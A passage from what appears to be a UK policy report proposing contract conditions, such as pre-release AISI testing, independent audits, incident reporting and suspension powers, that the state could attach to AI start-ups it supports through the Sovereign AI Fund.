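Britain could get most of the resilience without publishing the weights. The developer could give copies to the NHS, the armed forces and a few other public bodies, and let approved researchers inspect the model on secure machines. It could then publish the weights once comparable models were freely available. This would help start-ups less than immediate publication, because they would have to wait or pay for access. Someone might also still steal one of the copies.

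### Conditions that a state could attach

A contract can cover the committee's main gaps for supported companies before Parliament passes a law.

| Gap | Condition in the contract | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | AISI receives the model 30 days before release, including a version without refusal training | AISI needs enough staff to test it in time |
| Verification | An auditor that neither the company nor the fund has chosen checks its safety claims | Few auditors have the skills |
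| Incident reports | The company tells AISI about serious incidents within 24 hours, even if they happen during training | It may fear that investors will find out |
| Power to stop | The state can suspend public compute and further payments if a model passes an agreed danger threshold | Ministers have to be willing to do it |
| Irreversible release | The company doesn't publish weights until AISI has tested a copy with the safeguards removed | Delay makes an open model less useful |

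The conditions should depend on what a system can do as well as on its size. Twig Bio designs microbes and Agon trains military AI, and either could create serious risks with a model far below the EU's threshold. Doubleword, which makes other developers' models cheaper to run, probably needs few conditions beyond good security.

The state's small shareholdings give it too little control to obtain these promises. Compute, NHS data and public contracts give ministers more leverage, because companies can't easily get them elsewhere and officials can withhold them later. Any promise should also bind a future owner of the company, since Google weakened its early promises about DeepMind's technology after buying the laboratory.

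Someone outside the fund should decide whether a company has complied. AISI could run the tests and publish the results, and a minister with no responsibility for the investments could decide whether to suspend support. The state should pay for the extra work at small companies, since a start-up that has to fund its own audits may skimp on them.

The Sovereign AI Fund doesn't appear to publish any safety conditions. Its published criteria for free compute don't include safety, and its investment announcements mention no duty to let AISI test a model, report incidents or delay a release. The fund hasn't published its individual contracts, which may contain such duties.
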